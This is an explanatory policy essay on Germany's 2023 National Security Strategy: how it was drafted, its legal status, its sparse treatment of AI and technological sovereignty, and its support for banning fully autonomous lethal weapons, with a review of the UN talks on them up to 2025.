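# Germany's 2023 National Security Strategy and its treatment of artificial intelligence

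## How the Strategy was written and what kind of document it is

On 14 June 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz's cabinet adopted Germany's first National Security Strategy ("the Strategy"). The 75-page English edition has the motto "Robust. Resilient. Sustainable." and covers subjects including Russia's war against Ukraine, cyberattacks, supply chains, the climate and pandemics. The words "artificial intelligence" appear in it once, in a sentence on cybersecurity research, but its passages on key technologies, the military use of new technologies and autonomous weapons also bear on AI. Germany's commitments under these passages depend partly on how the government wrote the Strategy and what legal force it has.

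Earlier governments had no document of this kind. They set out security policy in defence white papers, the last in 2016, and in separate papers on subjects such as crisis prevention (2017) and cybersecurity (2021). In *Integrierte Sicherheit für Deutschland?*, a 2025 volume of essays on the Strategy, Janusch and Dörfler suggest reasons why Germany went without one while the United States, Britain and France did not, including a pacifist political culture, antimilitarist public opinion and the worry that other countries might mistake a list of German interests for great-power ambition. At the press conference on 14 June 2023, Scholz said that the white papers had dealt with defence alone, while the new text took in the work of many ministries. The federal government's transcript, *Pressekonferenz von Bundeskanzler Scholz, Bundesministerin Baerbock, Bundesminister Lindner, Bundesminister Pistorius*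 (2023), is also one of the main sources on the drafting.

### From the coalition agreement to the cabinet decision

The other main source is an insider's account by Karl-Heinz Kamp, who worked in the defence ministry until 2023. *Der Weg zur Nationalen Sicherheitsstrategie* (Kamp, 2023) follows the text from its first mention to the cabinet. The strategy began as one sentence in the coalition agreement of November 2021, in which the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the Free Democrats (FDP) undertook to present a "comprehensive" strategy in the new government's first year. The sentence appeared in a chapter on multilateralism that Kamp likens to a remnants counter, near plans for citizens' dialogues and for the UN's offices in Bonn. Officials in the ministries were not keen, and many expected endless rounds of coordination that would produce another watered-down paper to be shelved.

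In early February 2022 the Foreign Office, under the Green minister Annalena Baerbock, told the interior and defence ministries that it intended to take the lead on the Strategy. Its outline filled less than a page and contained nothing about Russia's increasingly obvious preparations for war. It proposed a permanent staff in the Foreign Office to write the text, so that the result would not be a patchwork of paragraphs from different ministries.

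Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days later Scholz announced a *Zeitenwende*, or turning point, with 100 billion euros for the armed forces (the Bundeswehr), a rethink of the restrictive policy on arms exports and the purchase of American F-35 aircraft. Kamp judged that this turned a project people had not taken seriously into a "godsend", because a change on that scale needed new thinking behind it. Baerbock publicly launched the drafting on 18 March with a speech on three themes: the inviolability of life, the security of freedom, and the security of the natural resources on which life depends. These became the three parts of the finished document.

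At the end of March the ministries met and agreed that the text would first define national interests and goals, then describe risks and threats, and finally set out fields of action and priorities. They wanted at most 50 pages and a cabinet decision in mid-December 2022, but missed both targets.

Consultations ran through the spring and summer. Janusch and Dörfler count seven workshops, two "Open Situation Rooms" and a closing event with citizens. They also list exchanges with researchers, associations and allies, and an online debate platform that the Foreign Office set up with the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank. German officials travelled to Paris, London, Washington and Israel to learn how others had written their strategies. According to Kamp, the Americans warned that the public would remember one or two messages at most, and the British advised the Germans to gather views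 from the bottom up and then decide from the top down. Neither account makes clear how far the citizens' workshops shaped the text. Researchers cited by Janusch and Dörfler describe the workshops as "controlled politicisation".

The drafting staff presented a first version in October 2022. Defence officials had feared that it would play down military questions, and Kamp reports their surprise at how plainly it dealt with Russia and with China's arms build-up. By the end of January 2023 talks among state secretaries and ministers had reduced the open points to four:

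- whether to write in NATO's target of spending two percent of GDP on defence;
- whether to amend the constitution so that the federal level gains powers over disaster protection from the Länder, the German states;
- whether development spending should rise in step with defence spending;
- whether to create a national security council.

Janusch and Dörfler, who draw on press reports as well as on Kamp, add three more quarrels: over the tone and detail of the passages on China, over money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and over "hackbacks", or counterattacks on the computers from which a cyberattack comes. Neither list includes artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons, and nobody raised them at the press conference. The coalition does not seem to have fought over either subject.

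Only the two-percent target survived, and accounts differ on why the other proposals were dropped. Kamp writes that Scholz prevailed over Baerbock on the security council, but both of them told the press that they had jointly come to see no need for one. Baerbock said that her proposal on disaster protection was dropped because the government had to reach an understanding with the Länder. There are also two explanations for the wording of the surviving target, and both may well be true. The Strategy promises two percent only "as an average over a multi-year period", which Kamp treats as a dilution of what the defence ministry had wanted. The finance minister, Christian Lindner of the FDP, said that the government had copied the phrase word for word from the law on the special fund for the Bundeswehr, which it had negotiated with the opposition.

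The cause of the last delay is the least clear. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius approved the text on 16 March 2023, and by the end of that month comments from the remaining ministries had changed nothing fundamental, yet another three months passed before the Strategy was presented. Kamp blames the jealousies and party quarrels usual in coalitions but does not say who quarrelled over what. When a journalist asked why the ministers had not presented the Strategy in February, as planned, Scholz replied that they had done great work and were now finished. The opposition Christian Democrats had meanwhile drafted a motion, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Deutschland braucht eine Nationale Sicherheitsstrategie* (2023) ("Germany needs a National Security Strategy"), complaining that the country still had no strategic answer to a changed world.

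These witnesses all had interests of their own. Kamp wrote while working at a ministry that, he says, kept its essential points in the text through all eight drafts, and the ministers at the press conference had good reason to appear united. Janusch and Dörfler rely on Kamp and *Der Spiegel* for much of this part of the history, so their agreement with him only weakly confirms his account.

### Integrated Security and the three parts

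The document's guiding idea is Integrated Security, which the government defines as "the collaborative interaction of all relevant actors, resources and instruments" against external threats. The Foreign Office's *National Security Strategy adopted by the German Federal Cabinet* (Auswärtiges Amt, 2023) explains it more simply, saying that security is part of every policy field and every field can contribute to it. At the press conference, Baerbock gave the example of Germany's largest gas store, at Rehden, which passed to the Russian company Gazprom in 2015. Baerbock, who sat on the Bundestag's economic committee at the time, recalled that specialists may have asked whether the sale was a security question, but it went ahead. Under Integrated Security, officials are supposed to ask that question routinely.

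Kamp is more critical of the term, which he says "could mean anything and everything". That seems fair, since an idea that covers NATO, tap water and plant breeding gives little help in ranking them. It does affect AI, though, by making technology policy part of security policy.

The Strategy opens with two forewords, a summary and a chapter on Germany's interests and surroundings. Most of the text is in the three parts that follow. The robust part (*wehrhaft*, able to defend oneself) covers defence, civil protection, the European Union, crises abroad, development policy and arms control. One of its measures is to promote the development and introduction of precision deep-strike weapons. The resilient part covers democracy, the international order, human rights, the economy, technology, cyberspace and outer space. In it the government promises, for instance, to turn the Federal Office for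 Information Security into a central hub for cooperation between the federal level and the Länder. The sustainable part covers the climate, ecosystems, food and pandemics. Its measures include a study of how the climate crisis affects national security, which academic institutions are to write in cooperation with the Federal Intelligence Service.

The passages that matter for AI are in the first two parts. The robust part has a few lines on new military technologies in its opening chapter, on defence, and a sentence on lethal autonomous weapons in its last chapter, on arms control. The resilient part has neighbouring chapters on technology and cyberspace, and the single mention of AI is in the cyberspace chapter. The sustainable part contains nothing comparable.

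Which part of the Strategy a measure appears in matters little. The German government's three-page overview, *Nationale Sicherheitsstrategie*, lists a planned law on critical infrastructure under resilience and counter-espionage under robustness, while the Strategy itself does the reverse.

### A cabinet decision, not a law

The Foreign Office sent the German text to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on the day of adoption. The parliamentary paper, the Bundesregierung's *Nationale Sicherheitsstrategie* (2023), is headed *Unterrichtung* ("for information"). The government did not need the members' consent.

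The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, examined the legal status of government strategies in *Zur Zulässigkeit eines Parlamentsvorbehaltes für „Strategien“ der Bundesregierung* (2024), using this one as an example. The paper treats them as political plans and declarations of intent. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, has no general rule that the Bundestag must approve such strategies, but the Bundestag has more control over the measures that carry them out. Any measure that substantially affects citizens' freedom or equality needs a basis in statute, and any spending must be covered by a budget that the Bundestag has passed.

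The drafters also kept the text general on purpose. Kamp writes that they meant it as an "umbrella document" from which ministries would derive more specific strategies, including ones on China and space. At the press conference, Baerbock defended this by saying that nobody reads 2,000 pages. Some members of the Bundestag counted 15 strategies that the government had announced it would write or update, and suggested calling the document an "announcement brochure". They did so in the preamble to questions that the Bundesregierung (2023) answered that August.

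### Telling a promise from an aim

The Strategy has no legal force of its own, so its verbs are the best guide to what the government committed to. A plain "will" before a task the government can finish is a firm promise. Examples are "We will set up the German Agency for Transfer and Innovation" and the commitment to draw up a space security strategy, because anyone can check later whether the agency or the paper exists. Many sentences use "will" with a verb that has no end point, such as "strengthen", "expand" or "promote". Those are promises too, but the government could claim to have kept them by doing very little.

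The Strategy uses "strives", "endeavours", "aims", "wants" and "supports" for aims, often ones the government cannot achieve alone. The government "aims" to create a new federal power to repel severe cyberattacks because this would require amending the Basic Law, which takes a two-thirds majority. It "supports" an international ban on a weapon because a ban needs other states. A phrase with "will" can also express an aim, as in the line that the government "will strive" to carry out the Strategy at no extra cost to the overall budget.

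The phrases "will examine" and "will assess" need the most care because they commit the government only to a review. The government "will examine" what capabilities and legal authority it needs against threats in cyberspace, and in the same paragraph it rejects hackbacks. Kamp says the Strategy contains formulaic compromises that cover up disagreements within the government. The cyberspace paragraph looks like one of them, given the earlier quarrel over hackbacks, though Kamp does not name it. Present-tense verbs such as "is improving" or "are continuing" mostly describe work already under way.

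In the English version of the Strategy, "will" usually translates the German *wird*, not the German *will*, which means "wants to". The translation is not always exact. In the German version, Russia is the greatest threat "for the foreseeable future" (*auf absehbare Zeit*), but in the English version it is the greatest threat only "for now".

Applied to the passages that bear on AI, this reading gives the following result.

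| Subject | Part | Wording | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for the responsible use of new military technologies | Robust | "will ensure" | Promise, no deadline |
| New behavioural approaches to arms control | Robust | "are endeavouring to develop" | Aim |
| Ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems not under any human control | Robust | "supports" | Aim |
| Which key technologies need national and European capabilities | Resilient | "will assess" | Promise of a review |
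| Help for providers of critical technology | Resilient | "will specifically support" | Promise, no amount |
| Cybersecurity research on AI and other technologies | Resilient | "are continuing to focus" | Work under way |

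## What it says on AI and technological sovereignty, and what became of it

### One sentence on artificial intelligence

In the sentence on AI, on page 59 of the English edition, the German Federal Government writes that its cybersecurity research continues to focus on "technological revolutions" such as artificial intelligence, quantum computing, quantum cryptography and speech recognition. In the next sentence, it names the research programme for IT security, "Digital. Sovereign. Secure." It does not explain in either sentence what the research on AI is for. The wording could cover AI that helps defenders find weaknesses in software, AI that helps attackers do the same, or attacks on AI systems themselves. Two of the four examples also overlap, since speech recognition is a branch of AI.

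The German text that the federal government sent to the Bundestag also mentions *Künstliche Intelligenz* only once, in the same sentence, and never uses the common abbreviation *KI*. The German wording is slightly closer to a warning, because it presents AI as one cause of *technologische Umbrüche* (technological upheavals), while the English version calls AI itself a "revolution".

AI is missing from several places where a reader in 2026 would expect it. In the chapter on democracy, the government promises a strategy against disinformation, better tools for spotting manipulative communication early, more applied research and lessons in media literacy, but it does not mention AI-generated text, images or voices. The government also promises to improve the intelligence services' analytical capabilities without mentioning AI as a tool. The survey of threats has a sentence on international competition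 over technology but nothing on AI. No passage deals with risks from advanced AI, such as a system that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its operators cannot control.

Oddly, the strategy does not connect AI with disinformation, although German law already did. Since 2021, the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance has required foreign investors to notify the government before they buy a large stake in German companies that make certain AI products, including AI that can imitate people to spread disinformation.

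Timing partly explains these omissions. The drafting staff presented their first version in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, six and a half months before the cabinet adopted the Strategy. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023, two days before Pistorius approved the text. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By then it was late to add a new subject. But timing explains the absence of chatbots and extinction risk better than the absence of AI in general, because governments had been writing AI strategies for years.

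### The argument for technological sovereignty

The Strategy mentions AI in only one sentence, and its reasoning on technology in general matters more for AI than that sentence does. In the survey of threats, the German Federal Government writes that competition over technology can create security risks if a country loses free access to certain technologies and one-sided dependencies arise. The government draws on recent experience with other goods during the pandemic and Russia's war, which had shown how quickly economic dependence can become a security problem. Its first example of a vulnerable product is semiconductors. In her foreword, Baerbock writes that Germany paid for Russian gas two and three times over with its national security.

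According to the technology chapter (pages 57 and 58), key technologies are both a tool and a driver of competition between states, so the state cannot leave them entirely to the market. It has to select the technologies that matter, build up knowledge about them, set the legal framework, find money and help create a market. At the European level, the government wants more investment in digital technologies, common standards for key technologies and more capacity to design and produce the most innovative ones.

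The government defines technological sovereignty as the ability to use key technologies, and help shape them internationally, in line with Germany's values. A country can buy a good deal of its technology from abroad and still meet that definition. In the chapter on the economy, the government adds that Germany should reduce critical dependencies without harming its openness or its capacity to innovate.

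The weak point is that the Strategy offers no test for what counts as "one-sided". New gas pipelines and terminals take a long time to build, whereas a customer who loses one AI model can often switch to another within weeks. But a supplier can cut off an online service in minutes, and the alternatives may come from the same country and run on the same make of chip. The relative importance of these considerations depends on how the AI is used, and the government gives officials no way to weigh them.

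Seven months before the Strategy appeared, Barker and Hagebölling (2022) urged the government to drop its "counterproductive ambiguity" about digital sovereignty and adopt a doctrine built on the "freedom to choose". Their report for the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, was titled *A German Digital Grand Strategy* and drew on a working group of 38 people. The doctrine would at least suggest a practical test for officials, which is whether they could go elsewhere if a supplier disappeared or changed its terms. The Strategy's definition is compatible with that test but does not include it.

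### The instruments

The first instrument is a commitment by the German Federal Government to assess which key technologies need national and European capabilities. Everything else ought to follow from this assessment, because the government cannot sensibly decide what to fund or protect until it has decided what it must be able to do itself. But the Strategy names no criteria, responsible ministry or deadline for the assessment, and it does not promise to publish the result.

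Anchor contracts are the main example of help for companies. A young supplier of a critical technology often has a working product but no large customer. If the state becomes that customer, the supplier gains a steady income, a reference to show other buyers, and the means to continue its research. Unlike a research grant, an anchor contract gives the state something it can use. The danger is that officials commit to a product worse than the foreign one and keep paying for it because the supplier would fail without them.

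Investment screening is meant to protect existing capabilities. It allows the government to examine foreign purchases of German companies and prohibit them. The government intends to "continue to use" this power to protect supplies, avoid dependence in critical infrastructure and stop the transfer of sensitive technology, but the Strategy adds nothing new to the instrument.

Three public agencies are supposed to produce new technology or bring it into use. The Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation (SPRIND), founded in 2019, backs risky projects that could create new markets, and the government promises to strengthen it. The planned German Agency for Transfer and Innovation (DATI) was to help research results reach companies and public bodies, with an emphasis on regional networks. The Cyberagency, which commissions research on cybersecurity, is to grow so that it can promote particular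 technologies and help preserve digital sovereignty in cyberspace.

The last group consists of rules and standards, mostly at European level. Technical standards determine which products work together, and a country whose engineers help write them is less likely to end up with incompatible products. The government promises to take a larger part in setting standards and to strengthen the EU's legal framework for new technologies.

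### A foreign AI model as a test case

An example that is not in the Strategy shows how these instruments would work for AI. Suppose a federal agency buys access to a general-purpose AI model from a foreign company and uses it to summarise applications. The model runs on the company's servers. After two years, the agency has built its software and staffing around the model. The company could then raise its price, change how the model behaves or withdraw the service, and its home government could order it to stop serving foreign authorities.

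| Instrument | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of key technologies | Establish whether Germany needs its own models, its own chips or only a second supplier | Provide any of them |
| Anchor contract | Give a European developer its first large customer | Guarantee an equally good model, or free the developer from foreign chips |
| Investment screening | Stop a foreign takeover of that developer | Affect the agency's contract, because buying a service is not an investment |
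| SPRIND | Pay for a new approach to building models or chips | Deliver a replacement soon, or with certainty |
| DATI | Help a university turn its research into a tool for the agency | Finance a large general-purpose model |
| Cyberagency | Commission research on how to find hidden weaknesses in such models | Make the company open its model to inspection |
| EU rules and standards | Require documentation, and make it easier to switch suppliers | Make a company keep selling in Europe |

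Most of these instruments would help over several years by making a European alternative more likely, but none would help the agency on the day the service stops. The closest thing to a fallback is in the cyberspace chapter, where the Federal Government promises several IT infrastructures that are independent of one another, so that it can keep working in a crisis. This would help the agency only if one of them ran a model without any connection to the foreign company.

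Ordinary purchasing rules might do more in the short term. The agency could require software that works with more than one model, or keep a freely downloadable model on its own computers as a backup. Barker and Hagebölling pointed out that the federal government is the country's largest buyer of IT systems and recommended using that buying power to reduce weaknesses in security and supply. Conditions like these would apply to every purchase. The Strategy's technology chapter mentions only anchor contracts, each of which supports one chosen supplier.

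### How Germany compares, and what experts had wanted

The broadest comparison with other countries is CNTR Monitor's *A Global Perspective on New Military Technologies in National Security Strategies* (2024), by a German network of arms-control researchers. The researchers sorted the technologies in 19 strategy documents from 12 countries into 18 categories. Germany's text covers five, the fewest of any country: computing, communication, quantum technology, medical technology and conventional military capabilities. Belgium has seven, France 11, the United States 14, Britain and Spain 15 each, and South Korea 17. Germany's priorities resemble those of the United States less than any other country's in the study do.

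Germany's count of five looks too low. The researchers recorded nothing for it under space technology, although the Strategy has a chapter on outer space that promises a worldwide network of sensors. They also recorded nothing under missile technology, although the Strategy promises precision deep-strike weapons. The text mentions hydrogen, gene editing in plant breeding and autonomous weapons, but the researchers left those categories empty too. Counting all of these would give Germany ten, level with Japan and the Netherlands, though an equally generous reading might raise other countries' totals too. Germany would probably still be in the lower half of the table, but its last place is less certain than it appears from the figures.

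CNTR Monitor lists AI among the German strategy's leading priorities, which is hard to reconcile with the text, where AI appears only once, in a list of research topics. Perhaps AI ranks high only because the text names so few technologies. Spain's strategies, by contrast, treat AI and cybersecurity as top priorities, and the Polish government wrote in 2020 that machine learning and AI, among other technologies, created both opportunities and previously unknown threats. But AI also plays a comparatively small part in the military goals of the French strategies, and references to it across all 12 countries in the study are mostly vague about specific uses.

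A high count of mentions is a poor measure of policy, because governments can mention a technology without doing anything about it. The recommendations that Barker and Hagebölling published in 2022 are a better measure, since they addressed some of them directly to the coming Strategy. They asked for a full mapping of critical technologies, showing where Germany leads, where it keeps pace and where it must reduce its dependence. The promised assessment partly meets this request. They also wanted the Strategy to extend checks on the trustworthiness of suppliers from 5G mobile networks to other technologies, including AI, with different treatment for allies and authoritarian states. The government did less to meet this request. It promised to review its existing power to check critical components in communication networks, but did not extend that power to AI.

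The best defence of the Strategy is that, as an umbrella document, it did not need to repeat AI policy that was being made elsewhere. Germany had adopted a national AI strategy in 2018 and revised it in 2020. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in 2021, and the European Parliament settled its negotiating position on the same day that the German cabinet adopted the Strategy. CNTR Monitor makes a similar allowance for Britain, where separate strategies cover digital and military technology in more detail.

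This defence is reasonable for research funding and consumer protection but weaker for security. The National Security Strategy refers by name to Germany's hydrogen and water strategies and to the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, so a reference to the AI strategy or the AI Act would have taken one line. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a national security strategy was the obvious place to set a direction for those uses.

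### What followed

The first follow-up document was the Strategy on China, which the cabinet adopted on 13 July 2023. It calls for Germany to reduce its dependence on China in critical areas while continuing to trade, an approach known as de-risking. For AI, this addresses only the part of the problem that involves Chinese suppliers and investors. The best-known general-purpose models of 2023 came from American companies, and the government produced no comparable document on technological dependence on an ally. Barker and Hagebölling rejected any course equidistant between Washington and Beijing, so they would not have wanted Germany to treat the two alike, but a company from an allied country can also raise its prices or withdraw a product.

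In August 2023 the Bundesregierung answered the opposition's questions about the strategies it had announced. Work on several that bear on technology was at an early stage:

- The economics ministry was updating the strategy paper on the security and defence industry, but could give no date.
- The interior ministry was leading a revision of the 2021 cybersecurity strategy, which was to go to the cabinet.
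- For the strategy on disinformation, the ministries were still settling who would take the lead.
- No date was in sight for the new strategy against economic espionage and sabotage.

The opposition's list of 15 strategies left out the technology chapter, which promises reviews, support and an agency but no strategy. This made the assessment of key technologies easy to overlook. The answer also dates from only two months after adoption, so it does not show whether the government later signed anchor contracts, founded DATI or expanded the Cyberagency.

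At the end of 2023, a new law gave SPRIND more freedom to choose and finance projects without a ministry's approval at every step. This matches the Strategy's promise to strengthen the agency, and it is the kind of change Barker and Hagebölling sought when they asked for research spaces free of red tape. The law has no special provision for AI, which is one of many fields SPRIND can support.

The cabinet did not adopt the strategy for the defence industry until 4 December 2024, almost 18 months after the National Security Strategy promised it and a month after the Scholz coalition collapsed. It covers the industrial side of defence, so it could at most address the AI that the armed forces buy.

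The key technologies were eventually selected by the next government, under Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who had succeeded Scholz in May 2025. On 30 July 2025 his cabinet adopted the High-Tech Agenda, a research and technology programme that names six key technologies: AI, quantum technology, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, and climate-neutral mobility. AI thus went from an example in a sentence on cybersecurity to a declared national priority in just over two years. The list does not settle the Strategy's harder question of what Germany and Europe must be able to do for themselves. Answering it for AI means deciding separately about chips, data centres and models, because a German model trained on foreign chips would end the dependence on foreign models but not on foreign chips.

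## What it says on autonomous weapons, and German policy since

### The commitment and its wording

The only AI-related ban the Strategy calls for is on autonomous weapons. On page 45, the German Federal Government supports banning lethal autonomous weapon systems "that are not under any human control". Most experts use the term for a weapon that, once activated, finds, selects and attacks targets, including people, without a person steering or confirming each attack. States have not agreed on a binding definition, according to *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research staff.

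The German version matches the English one on the main point, describing weapons that are *vollständig der menschlichen Kontrolle entzogen*, or completely removed from human control. But *Ächtung*, the German word translated as "ban", is vaguer because it can mean either a legal prohibition or a shared political condemnation without a treaty.

Germany's rejection of autonomous weapons became narrower in 2021 and barely changed in the 2023 Strategy. In their 2018 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and the SPD rejected autonomous weapons that were removed from human *Verfügung*, roughly the power to direct them. The Scholz coalition's 2021 agreement added "lethal" and, more importantly, "completely". The Strategy kept both words and replaced *Verfügung* with "control", the term diplomats use at the UN.

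The commitment became slightly weaker in 2023. In the coalition agreement, the three parties said they rejected such weapons and would actively push for their *Ächtung*. The Strategy keeps the support for a ban but leaves out the rejection. This matters because a government can support a ban and still wait for other countries to agree before limiting its own armed forces. The omission probably made little difference while the coalition agreement applied, but the agreement lapsed when the coalition ended.

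### Rules of behaviour and guidelines for use

The sentence on the ban is in a chapter about arms control, which has traditionally limited the number of weapons a state may have. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, capped tanks and artillery pieces, and inspectors could count them. Counting does not work for software, which an army can copy or change overnight. On page 44, the German Federal Government therefore says it wants to develop "new behavioural approaches to arms control". These are rules on what states may do with a technology rather than how much of it they may own.

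The approach has advanced furthest in outer space. The *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2023*, the German government's yearly disarmament report, argues that a simple ban on all space weapons is unworkable because satellites have both civilian and military uses and are hard to inspect in orbit. Instead, 37 states, including Germany, have pledged not to carry out destructive tests of ground-based anti-satellite missiles. Other countries can check whether states keep that pledge, since a shattered satellite leaves debris. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a person or a program chose a drone's target.

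The Strategy's ban is partly a rule about how weapons are used, because the same drone can be under close human control on one mission and very little on the next. An inspector who examined only the hardware could not tell whether a country was complying.

The government adds the condition that arms control must not prevent technical progress. It has good reason to, since the software that recognises a target may also help a drone avoid a hospital. But a ministry or a manufacturer could cite the condition against almost any limit on development.

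The other relevant passage is on page 32, in the chapter on defence. The government promises to promote the development and introduction of "highly advanced capabilities". It also promises guidelines for the responsible use of new technologies, so that ethical and legal standards are upheld. It does not say who will write the guidelines, whether the public will see them, or whether a weapon may enter service before they exist.

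The disarmament report gives some idea of what the government had in mind. It describes "Principles of Responsible Use", written into plans for each technology, as central to the government's approach. NATO's 2021 AI strategy uses the same term and lists six principles, including lawfulness, traceability and governability (the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off). These are sensible standards for military AI in general, but they do not specify how much control a person must have over a weapon's choice of target.

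### A drone that picks its own target

Suppose a German unit launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The operator limits it to an area of five by five kilometres and a flight of 40 minutes, and sets it to search for armoured vehicles. After 20 minutes, enemy jamming cuts the radio link. Ten minutes later the drone's software classifies a vehicle as a match, and the drone attacks it and kills the crew, though nobody on the German side has seen the vehicle.

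By the usual definition, this is a lethal autonomous weapon system. Whether the Strategy's ban would cover it depends on what counts as control.

| What counts as human control | Present in the example? | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides to launch and sets the area, time and type of target | Yes | No |
| A person can watch the drone and call it off | Until the link fails | Possibly, from that moment |
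| A person approves each target | No | Yes |

The word "completely" in the German text favours the first row. An operator who has set three limits has some control, and the government wants to ban only weapons over which people have none. Under the second row, enemy jamming could turn a permitted weapon into a banned one in mid-flight, which would be an odd result. The third row would cover the drone, but it might also cover weapons that few people want to ban. Fersen (2026), in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz*, cites examples from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), including air defences and the systems that protect tanks by shooting down incoming projectiles. These weapons have been in service for years, and many follow simple fixed rules without AI.

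International humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, does not forbid autonomous weapons as such, but it requires the side using them to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The research staff of the Deutscher Bundestag note that people can make some of these judgements before an attack, while others depend on the situation at the moment of the strike. In the example, the operator can check beforehand that the area is an empty battlefield, but cannot know that the crew will be trying to surrender half an hour later.

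Under the paper's criteria for effective control, the operator should understand the system, be able to predict what it will do, monitor it and intervene in time, and someone must be responsible for the result. The paper treats broken data links as a special case. The size of the area and the length of the flight matter a great deal under these criteria. Fersen reports the ICRC's view that the longer and more widely such a weapon operates, the harder it is to predict whom it will hit. The Strategy's wording does not distinguish between forty minutes over an empty plain and a day over a town.

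Requiring a person to approve every target would not solve the problem either, because someone who approves each one in seconds is formally in control but adds very little judgement. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, cites reports that Israeli soldiers spent only 20 seconds checking each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, often confirming only that the target was male. She also cites research on automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which gets worse under time pressure.

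### A narrow ban and a second tier

If deciding to launch a weapon counts as controlling it, the ban would cover almost no real weapons, because someone always makes that decision and few commanders would want a weapon that ignored their orders. Germany's positions in the UN talks in Geneva also suggest that the ban would be narrow. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In 2018 the German delegation described the ability to learn and develop self-awareness as an indispensable feature of autonomy, a definition that no existing weapon meets. In July 2022 Germany, France and five other European states proposed outlawing systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. This is more realistic, but armies would still have little reason to buy such a weapon.

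Germany supports a "two-tier" approach to weapons with autonomous functions. The first tier would prohibit the development or use of weapons that operate entirely outside human control, and the second would set requirements for human control over all the others. The German government reports that it developed the approach with France and that a group of eleven states backed it. In May 2023, a month before the cabinet adopted the Strategy, Germany and Switzerland organised a joint statement on this basis, which 53 states and the EU supported.

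The criticism is fair to the sentence in the Strategy, which omits the second tier, but less fair to German policy as a whole. The strength of the reply depends on what the second tier requires. The loitering munition in the example would fall under that tier, and the strike would be allowed if the rule were that the operator must limit the area and time, but not if a person had to confirm the target.

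Other supporters of two tiers divide the weapons differently. The Bundestag's research staff, citing the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, describe a version that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or aimed directly at people, and limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of all others. This would make a drone that hunts for individual soldiers illegal even if an operator had set its limits carefully, whereas the German and French version could allow it. Governments and campaigners can therefore both say they support two tiers while disagreeing about the most important weapons.

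### The case for a national directive

Germany could also decide how much control its armed forces must keep over autonomous weapons without waiting for the Geneva talks. The United States has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase is open to interpretation, but the directive also requires testing and, for certain weapons, a review by senior officials.

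The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to the Christian Democrats, argues that the lack of a clear official position harms Germany. Officials find it harder to talk to civil society groups, whose worries the foundation considers partly well founded. Allies do not know what to expect when their forces work with German ones. Engineers and procurement officials lack a standard for developing, testing, certifying and buying future systems such as FCAS, the combat aircraft project with France and Spain. Germany also has less influence in the CCW. The foundation regards it as undisputed in Germany that the armed forces should use the opportunities autonomy offers while people keep control, and it wants machines to make as few life-and-death decisions as possible.

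The practical argument is the strongest of these. A company building a drone has to know whether it needs a confirmation button, what the drone should do when the link fails and how large an area an operator may set. A general promise of human control leaves these questions open. The government could settle them in a directive and revise it as the technology changed.

A directive is weaker than a treaty in that a government can rewrite it under pressure. Campaigners have mostly concentrated on international law. Human Rights Watch's *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026) warned that civilians would remain unprotected if states failed to act. Rohrbach argues that letting a machine decide on someone's death violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. She also warns that women and people of colour could be targeted by mistake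 more often, because facial recognition works less well on them. Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that machines may be faster and more precise than people and make fewer errors. If tests bore this out, it could resolve the worry about accuracy, but it would not address the argument from dignity.

In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, the legal scholar Marxsen (2026) finds that states have failed to ban fully autonomous weapons or to agree on a convention regulating AI in weapons, and that "relevant human control" still needs a more precise definition. He wants Germany to push hard for international rules, especially because the Bundeswehr plans to use weapons with autonomous capabilities.

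### The UN talks from 2023 to 2026

Before the Strategy, Germany co-chaired or chaired the informal meetings in these talks from 2014 to 2016. It also led the negotiations on the mandate for a group of governmental experts, which began work in 2017. In 2019 the CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them.

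In the months after the cabinet adopted the Strategy, German diplomats went further than its text required. The German government reports that it co-sponsored an Austrian resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee calling for a report on autonomous weapons from the Secretary-General, and that it was in the core group of states promoting the resolution. In November 2023 Germany and its partners asked for 20 days of talks and a mandate to negotiate elements of a legally binding instrument. They got ten days a year and a looser mandate to agree by 2026 on elements of an instrument "or other possible measures".

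In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with Germany in favour. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025). A new resolution that year called on the CCW states to complete the draft "with a view to future negotiation".

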